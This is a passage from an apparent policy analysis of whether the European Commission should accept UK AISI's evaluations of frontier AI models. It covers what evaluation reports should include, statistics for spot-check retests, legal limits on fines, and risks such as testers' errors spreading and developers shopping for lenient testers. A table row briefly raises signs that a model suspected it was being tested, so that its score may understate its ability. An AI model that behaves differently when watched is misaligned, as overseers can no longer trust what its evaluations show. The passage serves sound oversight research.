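| The design of the network, the limits on tokens and time, and the scoring rules | The method suits the question | Whether European hospitals and power companies have similar networks |
| All ten attempts, with complete records | Six attempts succeeded | Whether this ability creates a systemic risk in the EU |
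| Signs that the model suspected a test | How often testers saw them | Whether the score understates the model's ability |
| Attacks on the safeguards, and the result of retesting any repairs | Which attacks worked | Whether the developer has reduced the risk enough |
| Everything UK AISI left out, and any cuts the developer requested | The limits of the report | Whether to ask for more evidence or run a test |

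UK AISI should also explain how it thinks the ability could lead to real harm. Evaluators disagree about whether every test needs such a "risk model", as AISI reported after discussions between the Network and industry. A risk model would be useful here because the Commission could accept the six successes but reject AISI's explanation of how they lead to harm. British officials might assume that attackers need a stolen password to get started, while the Commission might know that attackers can get into many small European companies' systems without one.

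The Commission has staff who can read such a report critically. Its AI Office employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The office also has experience of similar tests, because it ran agents in the hacking strand of the Network's 2025 exercise.

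The AI Office might still want a spot check. If it made ten attempts and only two succeeded, the seemingly serious disagreement with UK AISI could be due to chance. Even if both institutes were measuring the same ability, a gap at least this wide would appear about 17% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). The two sides should therefore agree in advance how many attempts a spot check needs and how large a difference would reopen the result.

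Reading the British report would also save time. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. UK AISI had tested snapshots of Mythos 5 before the model launched on 9 June. If UK AISI had been able to share its results then, the Commission would have had evidence about the model nearly three months earlier, even if ENISA had still run the same tests.

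The Commission seems more interested in its own access than in foreign reports. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that when Anthropic was slow to provide the first Mythos model, a spokesperson said the Commission would use its new powers to obtain access "if needed". But the Commission was also stepping up talks about such models with partners including the US, Pisonero Hernández reported in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. The two aims are compatible, because a regulator that can demand access can check any part of somebody else's test that it doubts, and is therefore better placed to accept the test.

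The Commission could use a British report much more easily to decide which models to examine than to justify a fine. Before imposing a fine, it must show the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's answer, and the EU's courts can review the decision. If UK AISI refused to reveal its questions or explain a classified method, the developer could argue that it had no fair chance to dispute the result. The Commission would then need to repeat at least the decisive part of the test.

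The decision would also cover risks other than hacking. CSIS notes that the EU's rules include large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which American state laws on frontier models leave out. Even a perfect British cyber test would give the Commission no evidence about either risk.

### The case against recognition

The strongest technical objection to recognition is that a tester's mistake spreads to every government that accepts the result, as happened with the flawed Infineon chips. Random retests would reduce this danger. Suppose five developers release six models each in a year, one tester examines all 30, and another government gives each model a one-in-five chance of a retest. If the first tester has a persistent fault and each retest has a 70% chance of exposing it, the chance that the fault goes undetected all year is about 1%. With six models instead of 30, it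 is about 40%. Retests work well against a fault that affects every model, such as a broken scoring program, but offer little protection against a single unlucky miss, because about four in five models never get a second test.

Local conditions also limit recognition. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's AI website, recommends balancing standard tests with ones adapted to different languages, cultures and uses. Governments could recognise a common core of tests and keep the right to add local ones. But if every government added many, the developer would face as much testing as before.

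Recognition may also weaken the institutes that accept results from elsewhere. A finance ministry that can get British test results for free may ask why it is paying for a national laboratory. After a few years, the country might have nobody who could tell a good report from a bad one. Participating governments could prevent this by requiring every member to run some tests each year, on released models if necessary. That would keep staff in practice without adding to the work before a launch, but it would use up some of the money recognition was supposed to save.

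Developers might also shop for the most lenient tester. If four testers each have an independent 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability, there is a 76% chance that at least one will miss it, and a developer that tries all four could submit only that tester's report. The developer may do this in good faith, sincerely believing that the most favourable test was the most accurate.

Neutral assignment, as in the clearinghouse proposal, would remove most of this choice. Governments could also require developers to register each test before it starts and submit every result. Medical researchers register clinical trials for much the same reason. Registration would make shopping harder but wouldn't end it, because a developer could still run private tests to learn which questions are difficult.

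A more basic objection is that recognition may save developers very little beyond what reliance already saves. In the invented figures used earlier, one full tester and nine governments that read its report take up 1,840 hours of a developer's time a year. If the nine accepted the report without asking questions, that would fall to 1,300. But a second institute that retested one model in five would need about 580 hours from each developer for set-up and tests. With that safeguard, recognition would take about 1,880 hours, slightly more than reliance alone.

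The better argument for recognition is that it would give developers certainty. A developer that relies on nine governments' goodwill cannot know before a launch whether one of them will demand its own test. This hardly matters while most tests are voluntary and developers mostly keep to their launch dates anyway, but if several countries made testing compulsory, one late objection could keep a finished model off the market.
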